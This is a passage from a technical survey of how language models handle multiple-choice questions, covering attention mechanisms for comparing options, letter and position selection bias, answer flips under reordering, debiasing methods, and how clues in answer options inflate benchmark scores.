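A related experiment suggests that a model may score an option without working out the answer. Claude answers yes when asked whether 18+5=23, and no when the 5 is changed to a 6. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum and compared it with 23. Instead, some heads responded when the equation was correct and others when it wasn't, using features for numbers that are five apart. In the train question, a model might similarly reject 4:50 without working out 4:30. Checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding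 one, but it would still count as computing because the judgement depends on the evidence.

### Why a score on each option can't be enough

A model can't answer some questions by scoring each option at its own last token. Consider "Which of these hands wins at rock-paper-scissors?", with rock as the first option. Rock wins if the second option is scissors and loses if it is paper. The model hasn't read the second option by the end of "rock", so its state there is the same in both prompts, and no score at that token could be right in both cases.

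The same is true if the question comes after the options. When the model processes "4:30" in such a prompt, it can't yet determine whether the question will be about a departure time, an arrival time or the time halfway between, so it can record what 4:30 means but not whether it is correct.

Models can still answer many questions when the options come first. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 98.6% of ARC-Easy questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. If it had relied only on scores at the ends of the options, its accuracy with the options first should have been close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it must be able to choose in another way. But its error rate rose from 1.4% to 8.2%, almost six times as high, so putting the question first does seem to help.

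In three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a task, nearly the same attention heads also accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the right letter in both orders, and the most important heads had the same ranking. This may suggest that the model uses one mechanism for both orders. If so, that mechanism can't be scoring each option.

However, the comparison covers only one family of models and only heads that affect the output directly. Correct letter heads would be on the list in both cases, because the model has to output a letter however it chose the option. The difference could lie in earlier heads that determine which letter they read. Alternatively, the same heads might use a score when there is one and something else when there isn't. The identical lists are therefore weak evidence about how the model chooses, but its accuracy with the options first does show that it can answer without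 scores stored in advance.

### The same task with the question first or last

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model short lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. The model was right 99.3% of the time whether the question came before or after the list. They changed the model's internal states in both orders and found that it uses different mechanisms for the two.

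When the question came last, heads in the middle layers, which Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the fruit. To test what these heads' queries contain, the researchers took the queries from a prompt whose task was to find a fruit and inserted them into a prompt whose task was to find, say, a vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases the model then favoured the fruit in the new list. The rate was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries must contain the criterion, "is a fruit", rather than an answer the model has already found.

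The model also needs these heads. When Sharma and colleagues stopped 79 of them from reading the list, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. In a version with lettered options, blocking 45 filter heads reduced accuracy to 0.4%. So when the question comes last, the model compares the options with it at the end of the prompt.

When the question came before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now marking whether each item matched as it read the list. They removed any such marks by replacing the model's states at each item with its states for the same word in a text without a question.

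| Order of the prompt | Accuracy after removing the marks |
|---|---|
| Question, then list | 46% |
| List, then question | 96% |

Other damage from the replacement, such as the loss of information about an item's place in the list, is unlikely to explain the drop to 46%, because the replacement did little harm when the question came last.

They then planted a mark on a wrong item. They replaced each item's states with states from a prompt that asked a different question. Only one item's states came from a prompt in which that item was the right answer, and that item was wrong in the prompt being tested. When the question came first, the model picked the marked item unless the experimenters also replaced the state at the end of the prompt in the later layers. When the question came last, the mark had almost no effect.

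This is the best evidence that both accounts are right under different conditions. The model uses marks when it can make them while reading, and otherwise compares the items at the end. It also seems to prepare for the comparison even when it has marks to use. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still worked 40% of the time when inserted into prompts with the question last. This backup may be why accuracy fell only to 46% without the marks, well above chance for five or six items.

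However, the tasks were simple. A model can store the fact that a peach is a fruit at the token "Peach" before the question appears, and "fruit" is an easy criterion to put into a query. Filter heads found with the fruit task also worked for picking out people by profession, but almost never for picking out rhyming words.

### Passages that come after the options

Reading comprehension is a harder test, because the model has to judge each option against a passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four benchmarks. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

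The models rarely see this order in training, but that seems to explain little of their poor performance. The gap was nearly the same before and after training to follow instructions, and five solved examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options doesn't explain it either, because the models could repeat them correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

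Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones. Flan-T5 models, which let all the tokens in the prompt attend to each other, had a gap of only 2.3 points. Dream, a language model that doesn't process text strictly from left to right, had almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points.

They also changed what the options could take in:

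| Prompt and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with option states from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

The large drop from blocking attention probably overstates how much it matters that the options can attend to the passage. They can't attend to it in the passage-last prompt either, yet accuracy there was 12 points higher, so blocking attention must have disrupted the models in some other way. The two interventions that improved accuracy are better evidence. Giving the options states that reflected the passage recovered about 40% of the gap, and repeating the options recovered a little over half.

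Ok and Lee also make a formal argument. In a left-to-right model, the state at each token is a function of the tokens up to that point. If Q is the question, O the options and C the passage, the option states in a passage-last prompt are

```
h_O = f(Q, O)
so I(h_O ; C | Q, O) = 0
```

The second line means that the option states contain no information about the passage beyond what the question and options provide. This is true by construction. Ok and Lee infer that the model must compare the options with the evidence in a single step at the last token.

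When the options come before the passage, a model could still start working out which one is right as it processes the passage, because the passage's tokens can attend to the options. At a sentence saying that the train left ten minutes late, for example, it could record which option the sentence supports, and the last token could collect this information from across the passage. The experiments suggest that small models do little of this, though the architecture allows it. The attention rule also doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right option was "A" and only 9.9 when it was "D", since none of the options can attend to the passage. Ok and Lee suggest that it helps for an option to be close to the passage.

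### More tokens for the comparison

If the model struggles because it can't compare the options with the passage, giving it more tokens after the full prompt should help. When the open models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the accuracy gap between the two orders shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. This is hard to interpret because accuracy fell in both orders, to 58.1% with the passage first and 50.6% with it last, and Ok and Lee scored the written answers differently. The result for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is clearer. Without written reasoning, it scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Written reasoning reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

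Repeating the prompt lets the model read the options again without writing anything. In the second copy, every option can attend to the whole question, even if the options came first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. On multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as expected if models benefit from judging options while reading them.

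Across all of Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks, including some without options, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated text, not just the added length. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. The researchers point out that written reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the question anyway.

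### Scoring while reading, choosing at the end

A model that scores every option as it reads still has to compare the scores. An attention head can do this at the last token, because the softmax makes its attention to each option depend on all four scores. Suppose the head's query matches the ends of the four options in the train question with scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1. After the softmax, 4:30, which scored 5, gets 83% of the head's attention to the options. If an experimenter lowers that score to 2, 4:40 gets 53%, although its own score is still 3.

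This combination explains most of the results when the question comes first, including why changing the scores on individual options changed the answer in Llama, Qwen and Claude, while changing the winner signal after the last option did not. It is also compatible with options that depend on one another. In the rock-paper-scissors question, the model could score the second hand against the first, or compare both at the end. None of these experiments tested such questions.

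Evidence from the layers also indicates that the model compares the options after it has read and represented them. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how similar the states at different tokens were in 14 models on 12 benchmarks. In an early or middle layer, a few shared patterns dominated the states across the prompt. In later layers, the states again varied in more ways, and the relations between options, or between options and context, depended on the kind of task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared patterns were strongest about 11% of the way through the layers, but answers read out from intermediate layers were most often correct about 74% of the way through.

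Eliasof also replaced one option's states with those of a different text of the same length. The new text became the model's top choice in about one in ten cases, so the states at an option influence the later choice. But the edit changed both the option's content and any score, so we can't tell which mattered. The similarity measurements don't indicate which token influenced which.

Whether a model can choose without scores made in advance seems to depend on the question. A 70-billion-parameter model found the fruit almost perfectly when the question came last, but models of up to 9 billion parameters gained almost nothing from a passage placed last. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a peach as a fruit without knowing the question, but it can't tell whether an option agrees with a passage until it has read the passage. Model size may explain some of the difference, but it is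 a less likely reason because Llama-3.1-8B also found the fruit 98% of the time with the question last.

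## How much do option letters and order change the answer?

A model can compare the options correctly and still output the wrong letter. Suppose that in the train question, based on content alone, the letter for 4:30 gets a logit 0.5 higher than the letter for 4:20, but the model also adds 1 to the logit of "A" in every question. The model then answers "A" whichever of the two times is listed there, so it is wrong in the original prompt, where "A" is 4:20, and right if the two times are swapped.

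Researchers use the term "selection bias" for a model's preference for certain letters or positions, regardless of what the options say. In an ordinary prompt the first option is always "A", so a preference for the letter "A" looks the same as a preference for the first option.

### Telling a letter from a position

One way to separate them is to print the labels in reverse:

```
D. 4:20
C. 4:30
B. 4:40
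A. 4:50
```

With the letters rearranged, a model that favours the letter "A" leans towards 4:50, which now has that label, while a model that favours the first option leans towards 4:20 and answers "D". Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option also separates the two preferences, because it leaves only a preference for position.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind, covering 20 models. The researchers first moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

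| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B (instruct) | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points when the options are in their original order, but beats it when all the right answers are moved to "A". The letter a model tends to pick varies, even among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data, so letter frequency in that data can't fully explain this tendency.

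To find out whether letters or positions were responsible, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, measured accuracy in each group, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that "B" could label any line, and 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that a preference for letters was the main cause.

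The shuffling result is the cleaner evidence, because removing the letters also changes what the model has to produce. Without the letters, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still clearly preferred certain positions, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more uneven on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had been cancelling each other out.

Models that answer questions about images vary in a similar way. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) tested normal and reversed labels on questions at three levels of difficulty, making questions harder by making the wrong descriptions more like the right one. On easy questions, the models chose each letter about as often as it was correct. On hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as it should have, whether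 "A" came first or last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mix of letter and position preferences, and on hard questions it chose "D" far too often when "D" labelled the first option.

Moving the right answer without relabelling the options changes both its letter and its position, so the two effects can't be separated. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) found that some models did worse on teacher-training questions when the right answer was at "D", but they note that they couldn't tell from their test whether the models avoided the letter or the last position.

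Models also favour certain positions for the right answer when they write questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write four-option questions. Llama models tended to put the right answer at "A", Qwen and DeepSeek models at "B", and Gemini models at "B" or "C". When the models wrote the options without letters, the right answer moved towards the first position, so the letters seem to have weakened a preference for putting it first. If one model writes a test, another model that favours the same letters when answering could therefore score higher than it should.

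### How far can reordering move a score?

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) looked for the best and worst cases by using the answer key to choose, for each question, an order that led the model to the right answer or away from it. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% normally, 97.3% with the most helpful orders and 84.2% with the least helpful. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 64.0% normally, but anywhere from 24.6% to 98.7% depending on the orders chosen.

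These gaps of 13 and 74 points measure the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. No fixed arrangement of the benchmark would produce them, because the order that helps the model differs between questions.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that an answer changes when the model is unsure between its top two or three options and a preference for some positions decides the choice. The gap was larger on tasks where the models made more errors, and many of the affected questions had near-synonyms among their options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When they asked the models whether more than one option could be right, the answer was yes for over 94% of the affected questions, but this is hard to interpret without the figure for unaffected ones. Zheng and colleagues objected that the study never varied the letters, so its "positional bias" could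 be a preference for letters.

The order of the wrong options can matter too. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the right answer at "D" and swapped only the first two options. The swap changed the models' answers significantly and affected GPT-3.5 Turbo more than GPT-4.

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measured a model's preference for certain answer positions by using prompts with no meaningful content, so that the content could not affect its choice. When they put the right answers in the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

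### One score for two behaviours

These studies mix two measurements: how often the answer changes when the options are reordered, and which letters the answers favour. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) showed how the two are related and measured both in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options.

Ok and colleagues asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so a four-option question appears in four orders, with each option at each letter once. A model that always chooses the same option, such as 4:30, gives a different letter each time, while a model that always answers "A" chooses four different times. They say a question flips if the chosen content changes in any rotation, and they define the flip rate as the share of questions that flip.

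Questions that don't flip spread their answers evenly over the letters, so any unevenness in the total must come from the questions that do. Let K be the number of options, F the flip rate, and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on letter r is then

```
f(r)       = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)
f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)
```

The second line follows from subtracting 1/K from both sides. It says that each letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation over the letters therefore shrinks by the same factor:

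```
SD of f            =  F          ×  SD of g
pooled unevenness  =  flip rate  ×  positional skew
```

Suppose a fifth of the questions flip, and the answers to those questions are "A" 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. The deviations from 25% are 0.30 for "A" and −0.10 for each of the other three letters. Their squares add up to 0.12 and average 0.03, and the square root of that average is 0.173. Multiplying by the flip rate of 0.2 gives a pooled unevenness of 0.035.

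A model that behaves quite differently can get the same score:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of flipping questions' answers on A | 55% | 35% |
| Share on each other letter | 15% | 21.7% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Share of all answers on A | 31% | 31% |
| Pooled unevenness | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Counting letters can't distinguish these models, although the second changes its answer three times as often. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, had nearly the same pooled unevenness as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, but with the opposite combination of factors. They also compared base models with further-trained versions. Among the pairs where both the pooled score and the flip rate clearly changed, statistically, the two moved in opposite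 directions in about one in six.

The identity is arithmetic and holds for any model, but only if every option appears equally often at every letter. With four orders picked at random, the pooled score typically differs from the product by about a sixth. The skew also doesn't separate the effect of letters from the effect of positions, because "A" labels the first option in every rotation.

Testing only rotations of the options also misses some flips. On the models and benchmarks where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate rose from 38% with rotations alone to 47%, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

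### A radiator in four orders

One of the flipping questions, from the ARC-Easy set of school science questions, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered "A" in all four rotations.

| Option at A | Letter of "heat" | Model's answer | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | A | A | not reported | not reported |
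| electrical | B | A | 56% | 44% |
| solar | C | A | 56% | 44% |
| light | D | A | 68% | 32% |

The first row uses the benchmark's original order, so the answer counts as correct in an ordinary test. Over the four rotations, the model scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

The probabilities look nothing like a guess, though. "Heat" got between a third and almost half of the probability at every position, and whichever option was at "A" got nearly all the rest. "Electrical" got 56% at "A" and almost nothing at the other letters. We would expect this pattern from a model that rates "heat" as the best option but has a bias toward "A" strong enough to outweigh the difference.

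### What goes with flips, and what goes with skew

Across all model-benchmark pairs, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The rank correlation between skew and accuracy was only −0.33.

Part of the first correlation is unavoidable. Every question whose answer flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But for four-option questions, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation among those results was still −0.88.

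Flips were also concentrated in questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities in the original order. If we pick one flipping and one stable question at random, the flipping one has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. Among questions that the model got wrong in every order, the figure was still 76%, so the gap isn't just another measure of accuracy. These results support Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that uncertainty causes the flips, but they don't establish it, because Ok and colleagues didn't manipulate the models' uncertainty.

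Ok and colleagues estimated the models' preference for particular letters, called a prior, on 5% of the questions. On the remaining questions, the answers that flipped were skewed towards the same letters. Dividing out the prior lowered the skew by about a third and the flip rate by only about 2%. When they assigned the same prior to the wrong letters before dividing it out, the skew rose.

The example with the extra logit for "A" shows both factors acting together. If 4:30 leads 4:20 by 0.5 logits and the other two times are far behind, the model chooses 4:30 in three rotations and 4:20 in the one where 4:20 is at "A", so it answers "A" in two of the four rotations. The answer flips because the two options are close, and it flips to 4:20 in that rotation because the model prefers "A".

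### Two ways to correct the answers

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of each letter is proportional to a product:

```
P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief in the content shown at i
```

PriDe estimates the prior without the answer key. It runs a small sample of questions through all their rotations and, for each question, multiplies together the probabilities each letter received. Each option appears once at each letter, so the beliefs contribute the same factor to every letter's product, and any remaining differences come from the prior. With four options, taking the fourth root of each product and rescaling gives the prior. PriDe averages this over the sample and divides it out of the answers to all the other questions, which then need only one run each.

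Here is an invented case in which the correction changes the answer:

| | A (4:20) | B (4:30) | C (4:40) | D (4:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the content | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Prior for the letter | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model's probability | 46% | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| After dividing by the prior | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the option the model had ranked second.

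The other approach is to ask each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order, so that the options at "A" and "D" trade places, as do those at "B" and "C". For each option, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities the model gives it in the two orders, then takes the option with the largest product.

Reversal removes some preferences completely and others only in part. Suppose a model adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the logits of "A" to "D". Multiplying an option's probabilities from the two orders amounts to adding its logits, so these additions sum to 0 for every option and the preference disappears. If the model instead adds 3 for "A" and −1 for each other letter, the first and last options get 2 and the middle two get −2, so the preference for "A" becomes a preference for the first and last options. In the four-option results, about half of a typical model's preference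 remained after reversal.

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on questions with at least three options. The accuracy range in the table is the difference between the best and worst scores when all the correct answers are placed at a single letter. A ranking is reversed when two models swap places on a benchmark depending on the rotation. A wrong answer is stable when the model picks the same wrong option in every rotation.

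| Correction | Accuracy range (points) | Pairs of models with reversed ranking | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe barely changed the flip rate, even though it did about as well as reversal on the accuracy range. Almost as many questions started flipping as stopped, and PriDe mostly changed which letters the flipping answers fell on. Two models can change places in the rankings only if at least one of them gets some questions right in one order and wrong in another, which helps explain why PriDe didn't make the rankings more stable.

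If PriDe's assumption were exactly true, removing the prior would end all flips, because the model's belief in each option wouldn't depend on the order. The remaining flips may come from errors in estimating the prior, from preferences that vary between questions, or from the model judging options differently when their order changes. Ok and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

Reversal removed about a third of the flips, but about two in five of the questions it settled ended on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the model had already chosen that option most often, so reversal usually reinforced an existing mistake. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders removes every flip by construction, even when the model doesn't know the answer.

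### Do current commercial models still flip?

Ok and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects, asking for a one-letter reply. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after reordering may have nothing to do with the order. To measure this, the researchers sent each question twice with its options in the original order.

| Model | Answers that differed, same order twice | Answers that differed, two different orders | Flip rate over four orders |
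|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

The first two columns are comparable because each is based on two replies per question. The flip rate is based on four, which gives random variation more chances to change the answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed its answers more often when the options were reordered, by about 4 points. None of the three models showed a detectable bias toward particular letters.

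This is a large change from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose MMLU score moved by 13 points depending on the position of the right answers. But order might have more of an effect on a harder benchmark, because MMLU dates from 2020 and is no longer hard for leading models, and open models change their answers mainly when the choice between options is close. For GPT-6 Luna, the larger problem is that one reply in six changes between runs even when the options stay in the same order, so a single run is a poor guide to its answer on any one question.

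### Where does the preference come from?

The most detailed account of an internal cause is for GPT-2, a very old model family. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested its four sizes on questions whose right answer was never "A". GPT-2 Large still answered "A" at least 97% of the time on all five of their datasets. GPT-2 Small did so 32% to 63% of the time.

Li and Gao looked for the components that raised the logit of "A" above that of the right letter. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors, and the input determines only the weights. Li and Gao applied the unembedding matrix to each value vector to see which tokens it promotes. In late layers they found a few vectors that strongly promoted "A". They found one vector in GPT-2 Large in every dataset, and the tokens it promoted most were "A", "An" and other tokens beginning with those letters.

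In GPT-2 Small, one of the vectors promoted "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", which are common first words of a sentence. This suggests that part of the preference for "A" is unrelated to multiple choice. After "Answer:", a model may predict the start of a sentence, and "A" is the only option letter that often begins one.

Some attention heads contributed to the bias toward "A" by attending to it more than to the correct letter, though the MLPs seemed to matter more. The last one or two layers reduced the bias, but not enough to cancel what earlier layers had added.

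To test whether the value vectors control the answer, Li and Gao subtracted the direction for "A" from a vector and added eight times the direction for the correct letter. This raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy to between 97 and 100%. Because the edit supplied the correct letter, the result shows that a single vector can determine the output, but not that GPT-2 could answer the questions without it. Models this small often fail at symbol binding, in which case their answers would depend mostly on habitual bias.

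Later work found related components in larger models. *UniBias* (2024) identified attention heads and MLP vectors in Llama-2 7B that favour a particular letter regardless of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues had found heads in Chinchilla that mostly read one fixed letter, and some of the late heads that Wiegreffe and colleagues traced in Olmo also favoured certain letters. The preference therefore seems to arise partly when the model turns its chosen option into a letter, after it has compared the options. That would explain why correcting the final probabilities can remove much of it.

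Weak attention at the copying step may also contribute. The copying heads in Qwen2.5-VL focus more sharply on some sets of labels than on others, and *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* reports higher accuracy for the sets with sharper focus. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with weak attention letting other influences decide the letter.

### Training a model to ignore the order

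Correcting the probabilities leaves the preference inside the model, and removing the components that cause it may also remove something useful. A third option is to train the model to give the same answer whatever order the options are in. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted a common reinforcement learning method in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward.

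Normally each group contains answers to a single prompt, so nothing penalises a model for being right in one order and wrong in another. The new method puts several orders of a question into one group. For four options it uses the four rotations and the reversed order, samples several answers to each, and compares every answer with the average over all of them. The reward has two main parts:

```
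correctness:  +1 if the chosen content is right, otherwise −1
consistency:  +1 if it matches the group's most common choice, otherwise −1
total = correctness + λ × consistency  (plus small terms for length and format)
```

If two options tie for most common, every answer in the group gets −1 for consistency. λ sets how much consistency counts, which matters when the most common choice is wrong. An answer that matches that choice then earns −1 + λ, and a correct answer earns 1 − λ, so the correct answer earns more as long as λ is below 1. If λ is above 1, the training would reward the model for settling on its mistake, which is the side effect that Ok and colleagues observed with reversal.

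The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested each four-option question in all 24 orders. The method substantially reduced selection bias and kept overall performance high on seven benchmarks, some of which ask the model to pick the better of two answers. The training acts directly on the flip rate, whereas PriDe acts mostly on the skew.

### What a flip says about computing

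A flip shows that the content of the options didn't alone determine the answer, but the model may still have worked on the question. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini gave "heat" a large share of the probability in every position, so something in the model was tracking the content, and only the last comparison went wrong.

Option order may also change how the model compares the options. It reads "heat" in a different context when "electrical" comes first, and may score it differently, so its answer could flip even if it has no favourite letter. A failure of symbol binding would also cause flips. The flip rate does not distinguish between these causes, and if the model samples its replies, the rate also includes flips due to chance.

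A stable answer is equally ambiguous. It shows that the model is choosing by content, but not how the model arrived at that content.

Changing the evidence in a question and then rotating its options tests whether the answer depends on the evidence and whether it depends on the option order. If the train's journey becomes 60 minutes, a model that does the sum should choose 4:40 in all four orders. A model that has memorised the original question should also be consistent across the orders, but with 4:30, which is now wrong.

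## What does a multiple-choice score say about what a model can work out?

A model that can't answer a question still outputs a letter, and sometimes the letter is right. If the model works out a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, then on average

```
accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m
k        = (m × accuracy − 1)/(m − 1)
```

The second line is the first solved for k. A score of 70% on four-option questions gives a k of 60% if the model guesses among all four options whenever it can't work out the answer. But it can often rule out some options even then. In the train question, a model that can't add 50 minutes to 3:40 may still rule out two of the four times because a journey of under an hour must end before 4:40. If the model can usually rule out two options, the same score gives a k of only about 40%.

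The formula can also give too low a k, because it assumes that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model works out 60% of the answers, confidently picks a wrong option on 10%, and guesses among four options on the remaining 30%. It scores 67.5%, and the formula gives a k of 57% instead of 60%.

A single letter doesn't reveal how many options the model had ruled out, but other instructions can. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows six scoring schemes from school testing. With negative marking, the model may decline to answer, and a wrong answer on a four-option question costs a third of a point. With elimination scoring, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns a third of a point for each, or nothing if it crosses out the right one. These are the average points for a model in three states of knowledge, assuming that it crosses out only what it has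 ruled out:

| Scoring | No idea | Two options ruled out | Answer worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Negative marking | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Elimination | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Negative marking cancels the gain from blind guessing but not from informed guessing. Across 31 models and three benchmarks, it ranked the models in much the same order as plain accuracy. Elimination scoring changed the ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. Part of that change may come from differences in how readily models cross options out. Llama 3.1 models did so sparingly, which loses points even when a model could have identified the wrong options.

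### How well can models do without the question?

The wording of the options can give the answer away. Researchers test for this by showing a model the options without the question. In 2024, Balepur and two co-authors found that four open models beat chance on this test, and suspected that the models were inferring the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, with and without written reasoning, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the ARC science questions from the options alone.

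Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark pairs when models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the answer options. The most worrying results came from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Without reasoning, three models did about as well on it with only the options as with the full question, so clues in the options could account for most of their scores. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned first.

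Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 of the models' explanations by strategy. In some, the model relied on a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the question and then answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model picked the right option, and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. If these explanations are accurate, models answer some items correctly without the question by using knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

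We therefore can't simply subtract the options-only score from the full score. A model that can reconstruct a question and answer it could presumably answer the question when it is printed. It is better to replace 1/m in the guessing formula with the options-only score, as the chance of being right without working out the answer. GPT-5's options-only score is 55.7%, so a full score of 70% would give a k of 32%, and a full score of 95% would give 89%. This assumes that clues are as common in the questions a model can't answer as in the rest. If clues are rarer in the questions it can't answer, as they may be because easy questions are probably easier to reconstruct, k would be higher.

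One of the ARC questions asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues changed the engine to a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Guides for exam writers advise making the options similar in kind, and doing so here removed the clue.

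Other clues are harder to spot by eye. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
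| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce this problem. Without the question, models with no special training score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones. After correction for chance, the classifier's score rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because wrong options written by a model differ in style from right ones written by an examiner.

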